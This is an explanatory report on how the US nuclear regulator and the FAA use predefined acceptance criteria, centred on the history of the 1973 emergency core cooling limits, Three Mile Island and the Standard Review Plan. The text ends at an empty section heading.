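# Predefined acceptance criteria in nuclear licensing and aircraft type certification

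## How nuclear reactors and aircraft are approved

Predefined acceptance criteria are limits and conditions that a regulator writes down before it judges whether a design is safe enough. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used them for decades to license commercial nuclear reactors, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has used them to certify civil aircraft. A company submits a design with analyses and test results meant to show that it is safe, and the agency compares these with requirements that mostly existed before the company applied. The two agencies' experience may also be relevant to the newer question of whether to approve the release of a frontier AI model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability).

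### The criterion and what surrounds it

An acceptance criterion is a stated limit or condition that an analysis, test or design must meet for approval. It is distinct from the safety goal, the rule, the method of showing compliance and the evidence, though easily confused with them.

If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, and the fuel can overheat even after the chain reaction has stopped. A federal rule therefore requires an emergency cooling system. One of the rule's criteria is that the metal tubes around the fuel must not get hotter than 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in the calculated accident. The applicant's method is a set of computer codes and assumptions for calculating that temperature. Its evidence is the calculated temperature, say 1,900 degrees, and the experiments that give reason to trust the codes. The safety goal is the most general of these,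 a view of how much risk from nuclear power the public should have to bear.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates evidence from acceptance criteria in the same way. Its *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) states that the analysis is meant to confirm that equipment and operators together keep radioactive releases below acceptable limits. A calculated result can fall below a limit only because the method left something out. A design can also meet every limit and later have an accident that the limits didn't account for.

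### Layers of authority

*Hierarchy of Nuclear Regulatory Requirements* (Lochbaum, 2014) places the statutes passed by Congress at the top of the nuclear hierarchy. The main one is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Under that authority, the NRC writes regulations, which are published in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) and bind applicants. Regulatory guides and the Standard Review Plan, the manual that NRC staff follow when they review an application, rank below the regulations. These documents are guidance, so an applicant may take another approach, but NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2007) requires it to identify where it departs from the plan's criteria and justify the alternative.

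Adequate protection has no general definition. Travers (1999), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, a paper from the NRC's executive director for operations to its commissioners, recalled that the Commission had seen no need for one in 1990. The agency presumes that a reactor gives adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, a presumption Travers traced to a 1973 licensing appeal over the Maine Yankee plant. This gives reviewers something they can check in place of a vague statutory duty, and the NRC can still ask for more if it finds that the regulations missed something.

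Travers also explained how this floor relates to the safety goals, which the Commission had published in 1986 to express "how safe is safe enough". Up to the level of adequate protection, the NRC requires safety measures regardless of cost. Above that level, it may add a requirement if the benefit justifies the cost and the change passes the backfit rule, the agency's test for imposing new requirements on plants it has already approved. Once the risk is below the safety goals, the NRC sees no justification for adding more. Under the policy of the time, the goals applied only to decisions about reactors in general and were not a test for a particular applicant.

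Aviation has the same three layers, starting with a statute. *Type Certification* (FAA, 2007) summarises section 44701 of Title 49 of the US Code as requiring the FAA to promote safe flight by prescribing minimum standards for the design, materials, construction and performance of aircraft. The FAA publishes these airworthiness standards in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), where Part 25 covers airliners and other transport aircraft and Part 21 covers certification procedures. The lowest layer consists of advisory circulars, such as a guide to flight-testing transport aircraft which, like the NRC's guides, describes an acceptable way to comply without ruling out others.

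### From application to a running reactor

Almost all US reactors were licensed through the two-step process under 10 CFR Part 50, which the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes. A company that wants to build a plant first applies for a construction permit. The core of its application is a safety analysis report, in which the company describes the plant and argues that it meets the regulations. The report covers the design, the site, hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or reduce their effects.

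NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, compare it with the regulations, and publish their conclusions in a safety evaluation report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of technical experts independent of the staff, does its own review and reports to the five commissioners who head the agency. The Atomic Energy Act also requires a public hearing before the NRC issues the permit. This hearing used to come after most of the technical work, but the NRC (2026) moved it to the early stages of the review and refocused it on public engagement. The agency did not change the separate contested hearing, where opponents can bring legal challenges to an application.

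The permit lets the company start building from a preliminary design. During construction, the company completes the design and applies for an operating license, submitting a final safety analysis report. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, this report covers the final design, the plant's operational limits and its expected response to accidents. The staff and the advisory committee then review the plant a second time. There is a hearing at this stage only if it is requested by someone whose interests the license might affect. If the NRC finds that the plant meets all safety and environmental requirements, it issues the license.

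The drawback for the company is that it commits most of its money before it knows whether it may run the plant. In 1989 the NRC added an alternative in 10 CFR Part 52, the combined license, which authorizes construction and, later, operation. The applicant supplies nearly all the information of an operating license application at the start. It also lists the inspections, tests and analyses it will perform on the finished plant and the acceptance criteria the results must meet. The Commission authorizes operation only after verifying that the results meet those criteria. The public gets a last opportunity to request a hearing at least 180 days before the planned date for loading fuel, but a petition must show that the company has not met, or will not meet, one of the criteria.

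A combined license applicant can save work by citing existing approvals. An early site permit settles questions about a location, and a design certification does the same for a standard reactor design, which the NRC approves by writing it into its regulations. Nobody can reopen those questions at the combined license stage, and the NRC can change a certified design only on narrow grounds, such as a need to assure adequate protection.

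Only two reactors approved under the 1989 process had reached commercial operation by April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. A third route, 10 CFR Part 53, took effect that month, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026) reports. It is optional and accommodates many kinds of reactor. *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which both remain available.

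### From application to an aircraft in service

A reactor license covers one plant on one site. Aircraft come off a production line, so the FAA splits its approval into a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft.

FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides aircraft certification into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the proposed aircraft and applies for the type and production certificates, and the FAA assigns a project manager. In the second phase, the FAA establishes the certification basis, the set of rules that the particular design must meet, along with any additions, waivers or substitutions. The manufacturer then drafts certification plans that state which tests, analyses, inspections or simulations it will use to show compliance with each regulation. The FAA settles the acceptance criteria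 while evaluating these plans.

The airworthiness standards exist before any manufacturer applies, but some of the detailed criteria take shape during the project, after the applicant has proposed how it wants to comply. The applicant therefore has a say in how the FAA will examine it, and these criteria are "predefined" only in the sense that they come before the test results.

Testing begins after the FAA audits the factory and its quality system. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the drawings, since testing an aircraft that does not match would provide evidence about a different design. The manufacturer runs ground and flight tests and corrects any problems they reveal. The FAA issues the type certificate once it has verified that the design satisfies every requirement in the certification basis.

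The production certificate is a finding that the manufacturer can build duplicates of the approved design. According to FAA's *Production Certificates*, its holder can then obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing". Part 21 in the eCFR, the government's online federal regulations, defines an airworthiness approval as a document certifying that an aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The manufacturer does not have to show that the design is safe again for each new aircraft, so an error in the type certificate carries over to every aircraft built under it.

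### Who makes the findings

NRC staff write the safety evaluation for a reactor themselves, working mainly from information the applicant supplies. The FAA delegates some of its judgments to people outside the agency. Under its certification order, it can appoint designees, who take on the responsibilities of an FAA manufacturing inspector, engineer or test pilot, and it can also delegate to whole organisations. Many of these people work for the manufacturer, but they act for the FAA when they find that a part complies with a rule.

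How much the FAA delegates varies from project to project. Under its order, the agency decides this during the compliance planning phase, when it also decides how involved its own staff will be. It does not delegate establishing the certification basis, granting exemptions or issuing the certificate. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress tightened the supervision of company units that hold delegated authority.

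The case for delegating certification work to manufacturers is that they employ more specialists than the FAA and know their own products better. However, their engineers may have divided loyalties, a risk that clear criteria reduce but do not remove. Company engineers have little room to favour their employer when checking whether a wing carried a specified load, but much more when judging whether pilots will recognise an unfamiliar failure in time.

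### Why agencies fix criteria first

Without common instructions, reviewers who work years apart on different plants will ask different questions. According to the NRC's *NUREG-0800, Standard Review Plan, Introduction* (2011), the plan's main purpose is to assure the quality and uniformity of staff safety reviews, so that in practice two applicants with similar designs face similar demands. In a separate review plan for a plant to treat radioactive tank waste, the NRC adds the goals of stability and predictability, which matter most to a company deciding whether to spend years on a design. The same plan gives the public access to the criteria and provides "a defined basis" for evaluating later changes in what reviewers require.

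Setting the criteria early also helps prevent regulators from fitting the standard to the result. By the time an agency sees the final numbers, the company has spent heavily and the reviewers may have worked with its engineers for years. Suppose the calculated fuel temperature is 2,230 degrees. Without a written limit, the agency could easily conclude that 2,300 had been acceptable all along. If the limit was set at 2,200, the company has to change the design, improve the calculation or openly request an exception. An applicant can still adjust its assumptions until the result falls below the limit, so regulators need control over the method as well.

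The standing objection to a fixed list of criteria is that it covers only what its writers knew and thought of. The NRC now accepts part of this objection, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. In a rule proposed in July 2026, the agency notes that many of its criteria are fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose that reflect the knowledge and technology of their time. The proposal would let applicants offer alternatives without seeking an exemption. For example, one existing criterion requires them to analyse the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod, which helps limit the chain reaction. Under the proposal, an applicant could instead analyse an accident suited to its own design. The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped to bring a final rule before the Commission around the turn of the year.

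This would help applicants whose designs fit the old criteria badly. It would do less about hazards missing from the list, since applicants have little incentive to volunteer them. Both agencies have a broader duty that covers such hazards, but it helps only if someone notices them. The NRC can question the presumption that compliance means adequate protection, and section 21.21 of 14 CFR allows an aircraft a type certificate only if the FAA finds that no feature makes it unsafe for its category.

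In Britain, the holder of a nuclear site licence must produce an adequate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge the case using broad principles, most of which are not legal requirements. The consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) tells inspectors to put an overall balance of safety ahead of rigidly satisfying each principle, and to consider other approaches on their merits if they achieve equivalent safety. The licensee therefore has to think about its own plant's hazards rather than work through someone else's list, but it is less certain when it has finished. Industry representatives who contributed to *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a document on applying the "reasonably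 practicable" test, found it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough", and said this sometimes led to disproportionately conservative decisions or demands for further demonstration.

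## How the emergency core cooling criteria were set

The 2,200 °F limit on fuel cladding came out of a dispute that lasted from late 1970 to the end of 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and licensed nuclear power until the NRC took over licensing in 1975. It had approved dozens of plants based on calculations that no large experiment had tested. When some small experiments went badly, many of these plants were already under construction, and the AEC had to decide what such calculations must show and how far to trust them.

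### What happens when the coolant escapes

The fuel in a water-cooled reactor is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside thin zirconium alloy tubes, called cladding. Water under high pressure carries the heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water leaves as steam, a phase called blowdown. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at around 6% of full power. The emergency core cooling system has to refill the core before the cladding overheats, then keep the fuel cool until the decay heat has died away.

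Hot zirconium takes oxygen from steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. Hache and Chung (2001) explain in *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* that the reaction also makes the metal brittle well below its melting point. In cross-section, oxidised cladding has a skin of oxide, then a layer of metal stiffened by dissolved oxygen (the alpha phase), and a middle layer that was in a different crystal form (the beta phase) while hot. The oxide and alpha layers are brittle, so the cladding's strength depends on the middle layer, which thins as oxidation continues.

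The cladding is most likely to shatter when the water comes back. A film of steam insulates the hot tube until its surface temperature falls to roughly 475–600 °C. Then the film collapses, the metal cools abruptly, and a brittle tube can break into pieces. If many tubes break, the fuel may slump into a heap that water can't get through. An AEC task force concluded in 1967 that the core had to stay "in place and essentially intact" for emergency cooling to work. The limits on cladding are therefore a substitute for calculating whether a damaged core can still be cooled, which is much harder.

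### Poor test results and a hurried rule

For years the AEC had counted on the containment building to hold the radioactive material from a melted core. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history written at the NRC, reports that by 1966 the AEC had realised that the molten core of a large reactor might breach the containment. The main defence became preventing a meltdown, which depended on emergency cooling. The AEC planned to test emergency cooling in the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho from which researchers would deliberately release the coolant. Weak management by the contractor, a redesign and tight budgets delayed the project. By early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main nuclear tests to begin before late 1974.

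The Idaho researchers began with smaller tests, running four "semiscale" experiments in November and December 1970. The model's electrically heated core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor. The researchers let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure kept the coolant out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break. The model had a single cooling loop, while commercial plants have two to four, so water could bypass the core more easily than in a real plant. But nobody had predicted the result, and that cast doubt on the computer models that manufacturers used to show that their emergency cooling systems worked.

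At about the same time, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee found that the cladding tubes might swell by more than 100% in an accident, enough to obstruct the flow of water. Industry tests had indicated that they would swell by no more than 60%. Manufacturers also held that cladding would survive as long as the core stayed below 2,700 °F, but the Oak Ridge samples became seriously brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F or 35 minutes at 1,950 °F.

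The AEC set up a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, and tried to keep the test results quiet, but the *Washington Post* reported them on 26 May 1971. Most of the task force thought the cooling systems had adequate margins, but some members argued that the computer programs were unproven on key points. On 19 June, before the task force had finished, the Commission announced interim acceptance criteria, which took effect when it published them ten days later. In a calculated accident, the cladding could not exceed 2,300 °F, no more than 1% of it could react with water or steam, and the core had to cool before the cladding became too brittle. Applicants also had to assume that all emergency water injected during the blowdown, a quarter to a third of the supply, was lost.

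Some plants could comply only by running at lower power. Early estimates put the loss at 7 or 8% for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and at 2% for Indian Point 2 in New York. The manufacturers disliked these cuts but did not find the criteria unreasonable. However, Milton Shaw, the AEC's own head of reactor development, complained that the criteria were too conservative.

Walker attributes the haste mainly to politics. The AEC was reviewing more than fifty plant applications, a congressional committee was about to open hearings on licensing delays, and President Nixon had just put a new type of reactor at the centre of his energy policy. In Walker's judgment, the AEC "took a worrisome technical question and turned it into a public relations disaster".

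The interim criteria did not settle the matter. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology, said in July 1971 that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" and asked for a halt to new operating licenses. Three months later it attacked the criteria themselves. It considered the 2,300 °F limit too high and the computer codes inadequate, and it objected to the assumption that the core would keep its shape. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety work at Oak Ridge, had privately raised two of the same points with the AEC, without the group's alarming language. In December the licensing board for Indian Point 2 announced that it did not have enough information to grant a license, even though the AEC had written the criteria partly to reassure such boards.

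### Eighteen months of hearings

The AEC had by then opened the interim criteria to a public rulemaking, and hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Agencies usually collect written comments when making a rule, but the Commission also let participants question each other's witnesses and demand the documents behind their testimony, and it committed to basing its decision on the resulting record. By April 1973, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), the hearings had taken 122 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition that included the Union of Concerned Scientists, had used over 50 of those days to question other participants' witnesses.

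The questioning exposed disagreements inside the government. The AEC staff put forward thirteen witnesses for its own position, along with five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor in Idaho, some of whom disagreed with the staff. Two staff members who largely rejected the original staff position also gave their views. The AEC released internal memoranda, early drafts and secretaries' notes of discussions with consultants. In October 1972 the staff filed new testimony proposing stricter limits than those it had first defended.

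The intervenors also wanted the fifteen members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to testify, but the Commission allowed only written questions. The coalition submitted 86, and the committee answered 17 of them under oath. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) conceded that nobody had meaningfully quantified how conservative the approved models were. It agreed that the models' factor of 0.8 for the flow of water past the hottest fuel was arbitrary, and said that the true value might be higher or lower. It also listed many features of the models that experiments had not yet proved conservative, including the treatment of decay heat and of water flow from the break. Even so, it believed that with suitable choices for the uncertain inputs, existing reactors could run without undue risk to the public.

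In these answers, the committee conceded much of the critics' technical case but not their conclusion. It relied on engineering judgment that the pessimistic assumptions outweighed the optimistic ones. It acknowledged, in reply to another question, that nobody could confirm this by calculation while the individual uncertainties remained unknown.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted better cooling systems. Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) recommended design improvements for future plants even where the existing design met the criteria. Its *Report on Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1973) repeated the advice and suggested systems with so much water, delivered in such varied ways, that reviewers could judge them "without undue requirement for complex evaluation techniques". Acceptance criteria give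 a manufacturer little reason to improve a design that already meets them, and the committee was trying to supply that reason separately. It accepted the staff's final proposal as an improvement, provided that the AEC treated it as a "living document".

Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, three of the four reactor manufacturers, offered further technical information near the end. The staff refused to rely on it because it was incomplete and the other participants had had no chance to question it. The manufacturers broadly agreed with one another and with the staff on how much oxidation cladding could withstand.

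The Commission and the hearing board excluded evidence on what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident and how likely one was. The staff defended this by saying that the rule assumed a pipe had already broken and concerned only whether the cooling system would be adequate. Participants could raise the other questions in individual licensing cases or in a petition for another rule. The exclusion was reasonable for a hearing whose record had already passed 22,000 pages, but it meant that the most thorough public examination of reactor cooling left out the question of which accidents deserved the most attention.

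### The five limits and the evidence for them

The Commission announced its decision on 28 December 1973. The rule, 10 CFR 50.46, kept three of the four interim criteria with new wording and replaced the single temperature limit with limits on temperature and oxidation.

| Subject | Interim criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300 °F | 2,200 °F |
| Oxidation at any point on the cladding | No separate limit | 17% of the original wall thickness |
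| Hydrogen production | Reaction of no more than 1% of the cladding | No more than 1% of the hydrogen that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted |
| Shape of the core | Still coolable, with cladding not brittle enough to fail during or after quenching | Still coolable |
| Long-term cooling | Removal of decay heat for as long as necessary | The same, with the core at an acceptably low temperature |

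The temperature and oxidation limits rest mainly on experiments by D. O. Hobson at Oak Ridge, which Hache and Chung traced through the hearing record. Hobson oxidised cladding tubes in steam, quenched them in water and cut them into short rings. He crushed the rings at temperatures between 23 and 150 °C, some slowly and some with a blow. He then fitted the broken pieces back together to see whether the metal had bent at all before it snapped. The Oak Ridge researchers suggested that cladding should keep some ductility, the ability to bend without breaking, at about 275 °F (135 °C), the boiling point of water at the pressure expected while the core refills. In the slow tests, rings lost their ductility at that temperature once the brittle layers took up about 44% of the original wall.

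The staff first proposed that 44% as the limit. It later preferred equivalent cladding reacted, the share of the wall that would have turned to oxide if all the absorbed oxygen had formed oxide. A 17% limit on this measure, calculated with a standard reaction-rate equation, was somewhat stricter than the original 44%. Other experimental results were broadly consistent with the 17% limit. In six quenching tests at Argonne National Laboratory, the two tubes that broke had calculated oxidation of about 19% and 30%, though one at 21% did not break. In Combustion Engineering's crushing tests, only samples above 17% failed.

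A limit on total oxidation protects the cladding only if the temperature stays low enough, so the criteria also limit temperature. Six of the Oak Ridge samples spent two minutes at 2,400 °F, and more than 65% of each wall still consisted of the middle layer, which was supposed to be ductile. All six broke without bending because the middle layer itself turns brittle when it contains more than about 0.7% oxygen by weight. The metal can dissolve that much oxygen at 2,400 °F but not at 2,200 °F. Hobson's relationship between oxidation and brittleness held up to 2,200 °F and failed at 2,400 °F, and the AEC set the limit at 2,200 °F. Concern about a runaway reaction was secondary and would by itself have allowed a somewhat higher limit.

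The AEC set limits meant to keep the cladding ductile. The limits could have been looser if cladding only had to survive quenching, since unrestrained tubes often survived laboratory quenching tests with little ductility left. In a reactor, however, metal grids grip the fuel rods, and swollen rods may press on their neighbours. The commissioners called the tests reassuring but declined to license plants on them. They thought that nobody could anticipate every force on the cladding in a real accident, and that cladding that could still bend had a better chance of withstanding unforeseen ones.

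### Why the rule also fixed the calculation

The equation behind the 17% figure came from Louis Baker and Louis Just, who published it at Argonne in 1962:

W² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × exp(−45,500 / RT)

W is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, and t is time in seconds. T is temperature in kelvin, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin.

Cladding 0.635 mm thick, like the tubes in Argonne's later tests, has about 413 milligrams of metal behind each square centimetre of surface, since zirconium weighs about 6.5 grams per cubic centimetre. The 17% limit is therefore 70 milligrams. At 2,200 °F (1,478 K), the equation reduces to W² = 6.2t. If steam reaches only the outside of the tube, the cladding hits the limit after 70² ÷ 6.2, or about 790 seconds (13 minutes). If the tube has burst and steam also reacts with the inside, the cladding hits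 the limit when each surface loses 35 milligrams per square centimetre, which takes a quarter of the time, a little over three minutes.

Small changes in temperature matter a great deal. The 13 minutes shrink to seven and a half at the old interim limit of 2,300 °F, and stretch to nearly three and a half hours at 1,800 °F. (This treats the wall as flat and the temperature as constant. A licensing calculation follows the temperature as it rises and falls, and allows for the thinning of the wall where the tube swells.)

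Baker and Just's equation overestimates how fast cladding oxidises at these temperatures. John Cathcart and Richard Pawel of Oak Ridge later produced a more accurate equation, which gives only about 13% oxidation for the same 13 minutes at 2,200 °F. Keeping the 17% limit but switching to the newer equation would allow the cladding to stay at that temperature for about 22 minutes, with no change to the reactor. Hache and Chung therefore stress that the 17% limit applies only to oxidation calculated with the Baker–Just equation. The AEC would have set a lower limit if it had used the more accurate one.

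The same problem affects every other step of the calculation, so the AEC added Appendix K to the rule. It prescribes features of the evaluation model, which is the set of computer codes, assumptions and input rules an applicant uses to calculate how its plant behaves in an accident. The model must assume that the reactor starts at 102% of its licensed power, that decay heat is 20% above the standard values of the time, and that the worst single failure of emergency equipment occurs. It must still treat water injected early in the blowdown as lost. The staff also required applicants to calculate the swelling and bursting of the cladding, and replaced the arbitrary 0.8 flow factor with a calculation of flow in the hottest part of the core.

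Because the method was fixed, a company could no longer bring its result under the limit by choosing more favorable assumptions. The pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K also took the place of uncertainty estimates that nobody could yet produce. But the calculated temperature was no longer a best estimate of what would happen, which made it a poor guide to improving the design. The Advisory Committee had already made that complaint about the interim models.

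### The plants already running

While the hearings continued, reactors operated under interim criteria that the AEC's staff now proposed to tighten. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and others asked a federal court to shut down twenty of the reactors. When that failed, they asked the AEC to shut them down or reduce their power. They argued that compliance with the interim limits did not prove that a plant had the "abundant emergency core cooling" that one of the AEC's general design criteria required. The Commission refused, replying that the law required reasonable assurance of safety and that an absolute guarantee was unattainable.

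The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in May 1975. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Robinson (1975) wrote for the court that the interim criteria put specific limits on the general requirement, so a plant that met them also met the requirement. The petitioners had cited witnesses who criticised the criteria in the hearings. Robinson reasoned that if such testimony obliged the agency to close plants, the agency could never consider stricter standards without undermining the ones in force. The petitioners had taken no part in the rulemaking, and the court would not let them reopen it.

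The court asked only whether the Commission had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, a lenient test, and found that it had not. It did not decide that 2,300 °F was safe. In practice, plants could rely on a criterion while the regulator was replacing it. The staff's proposal for the new rule limited this period by giving operating plants four months to redo their calculations. Plants would also have to change their operation as soon as they submitted results that required it.

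### What later tests showed about the margins

LOFT ran its first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978. The hottest cladding stayed below 1,000 °F, largely because water still moving through the core during the blowdown cooled it. Appendix K allows little credit for this cooling. LOFT was much smaller than a commercial reactor and ran the test at reduced power, but the result supported the view that the Appendix K calculation greatly overstated the temperature.

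The margin in the cladding itself was narrower. Chung and Garde (1979) at Argonne found that the limits of 17% oxidation and 2,200 °F were conservative for tubes under thermal shock. In the early 1980s Japanese researchers fixed tubes at both ends before quenching them, so that they could not shrink freely. The limits still held, but by a much smaller margin. In the French Phebus test reactor, a fuel rod that had reached about 1,330 °C (2,430 °F) broke up with only 16% of its cladding oxidised. Two rods from an American test reactor failed at 12% and 6%, also after exceeding 2,200 °F. Hache and Chung found no such failure below 17% among rods that had stayed within the temperature limit, and concluded that the two limits work only when applied together.

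Since 1988 the NRC has let applicants calculate the accident realistically instead of following Appendix K, provided they also estimate the uncertainty and show with high probability that the result stays within the limits. Under NRC guidance, 95% is high enough. The Advisory Committee had asked for best estimates and studies of uncertainty in 1972, but these became credible only after years of experiments. The change let plants use some of the margin that Appendix K had required, for example by running at higher power. However, Hache and Chung warned that a realistic calculation of oxidation may not be conservative, because the 17% limit is based on the Baker–Just equation.

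### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant without a broken pipe. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, the pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as intended and then stuck open. The emergency cooling system started automatically. The water level was high in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the pressure, so the operators concluded that the system was too full and cut back the emergency flow. But water was escaping through the valve and steam was forming in the core. Over the next few hours the top of the core dried out and about half of the fuel melted.

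The cladding went far above 2,200 °F, and much more than 1% of it reacted with steam. But the containment held, and the NRC later estimated the highest radiation dose to any member of the public at about 0.1 rem, roughly a third of what an American receives from natural sources in a year.

The accident showed that a plant could meet the five limits on paper and still exceed them in operation. It did not show that the limits were wrong, since cladding that stayed within them would very probably have survived. The emergency system could have kept the core covered, but the operators misread the instruments and throttled it. Appendix K required applicants to assume the worst single equipment failure, but not to consider this kind of operator error.

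The rule covered small leaks, since it required applicants to analyse breaks of different sizes. But a sudden break in the largest pipe usually produced the highest calculated temperature, and it received most of the attention. The commissioners said in 1973 that the hearings had mostly concerned the first few minutes after a major break. The Advisory Committee had asked for separate analyses of small breaks "in all cases", with suitable safety limits. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power and was not damaged, and the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

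The presidential commission that investigated the accident faulted the NRC for concentrating on large breaks and neglecting smaller, likelier ones. Having a fixed criterion contributed to this, because applicants and reviewers put their effort into the case that comes closest to the limit. That case need not be the one most likely to damage a reactor, and likelihood had been excluded from consideration in 1972–73.

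### The cladding limits today

The 2,200 °F and 17% limits still apply to operating reactors. The AEC derived both from tests on cladding that had never been inside a reactor. Utilities now leave fuel in the core longer to extract more energy, and the NRC has acknowledged that foreign tests in the early 1990s showed that such high-burnup fuel behaved worse in simulated accidents.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cladding Embrittlement During Postulated Loss-of-Coolant Accidents*, a report on tests at Argonne, found that cladding absorbs hydrogen during normal operation and that this hydrogen accounts for most of the effect of burnup on brittleness. According to Hache and Chung, the 17% limit appears inadequate once cladding contains more than about 700 parts per million of hydrogen by weight. They believe this effect was unknown at the time of the hearings. The NRC drafted a rule to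 account for the newer findings but did not put it into force.

The agency's July 2026 proposal addresses the problem again, along with a newer one. At high burnup, fuel pellets can crumble, and if the cladding bursts, fragments may spill into the cooling water. Since 1973 the regulator has understood a "coolable" core to mean pellets inside their cladding and rods in place, a definition that is hard to reconcile with spilled fuel. Utilities want to use more highly enriched uranium fuel and leave it in the core even longer, so they need either to rule out such spills or to show that the spills are harmless.

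The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would create an optional alternative to the 1973 rule. It divides pipe breaks at a "transition" size, chosen so that larger breaks should occur less than about once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. For the common pressurized-water design, the transition size is that of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loop, typically 10 or 11 inches in inside diameter, compared with about 30 inches for the main loop. The existing analysis requirements would still apply to smaller breaks. A plant would still have to cope with larger breaks, but its owner could use best-estimate calculations without adding an allowance for uncertainty. The owner would not have to assume a simultaneous equipment failure or loss of outside power, and could count on equipment that does not meet the strictest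 safety standards. Under these assumptions, the owner might be able to show that no fuel escapes in a large break.

The likelihood of an accident, which the AEC kept out of its hearings, would thus help determine how strictly the NRC judges the cooling system. The NRC argues that owners could adapt their equipment to smaller, more likely breaks, which is in line with the lesson of Three Mile Island. They could also use the freedom to raise power, and the agency accepts that this could increase risk, within small limits. The dividing line depends heavily on expert judgment, because large reactor pipes have not broken often enough to provide statistics. The NRC collected the experts' estimates about twenty years ago. It recently checked them against operating experience and new calculations of how cracks grow, consulted two of the original experts, and found that the estimates were still conservative.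 Each owner would have to show that the estimates fit its plant's piping and earthquake risk, and keep inspecting welds in the plant's largest pipes.

The proposal would also change the legal standing of the cladding limits. The alternative rule would require a coolable core and long-term cooling, and applicants would need NRC-approved limits that address the ways their cladding can fail. The numerical limits on temperature and brittleness would move into guidance for the usual zirconium cladding, which would take the findings on hydrogen into account. A company with a different type of fuel could then propose other numbers without asking for an exemption.

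Spilled fuel would no longer automatically rule out approval. An applicant could argue that fuel fragments in the reactor vessel or the containment would stay cool enough. A panel of experts convened for the NRC thought that fairly simple calculations could answer the main questions. The NRC acknowledges that nobody has yet developed the models and tests for a more detailed demonstration, or set a limit on how much spilled fuel would be acceptable.

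## The Standard Review Plan for reactor applications

The cooling criteria are unusual among regulations because they contain numbers. A safety analysis report covers hundreds of topics, from flood levels to control room design. On most of them, the regulations are too general for a reviewer to check an application against directly, so for each topic the Standard Review Plan lists what the staff examine, the criteria they apply and the conclusion they must be able to support.

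### Why the staff wrote down their practice

The AEC had about 70 professionals reviewing reactor safety in the spring of 1972 and about 220 by the end of 1974. In *Implementation of Standard Review Plans*, a talk to an industry workshop, Schroeder (1974), a senior AEC licensing official, explained that the new reviewers were technically qualified but had little experience of how the agency's procedures and policies had developed. Companies complained of "ratchets", requirements that tightened from one application to the next.

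Joseph Hendrie, then in charge of technical review, started the project in 1973. About 30 senior reviewers each described their own job while continuing to do it. They produced roughly 220 plans, one for each major subsection of a safety analysis report, and divided the work among 15 specialist branches. They were told to record current practice without adding to it. Schroeder called the result a "snapshot", but conceded that writing the practice down precisely would reveal details that applicants had never noticed. From then on, a committee of senior managers would use the plans as a baseline when deciding whether to tighten or relax a requirement.

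Many of the criteria were solutions that the staff had already accepted on earlier plants. Reusing them helped reviewers treat similar plants alike but did not show that the earlier decisions had been right. When the newly formed NRC began using the plan routinely in August 1975, an internal letter described it as the product of "hundreds of conscious choices" by the staff and the industry. Commissioner Peter Bradford later told an NRC meeting that the agency based its assurance of public safety on a chain running from staff experience to the review plan to the regulations.

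### Editions from 1975 to 2026

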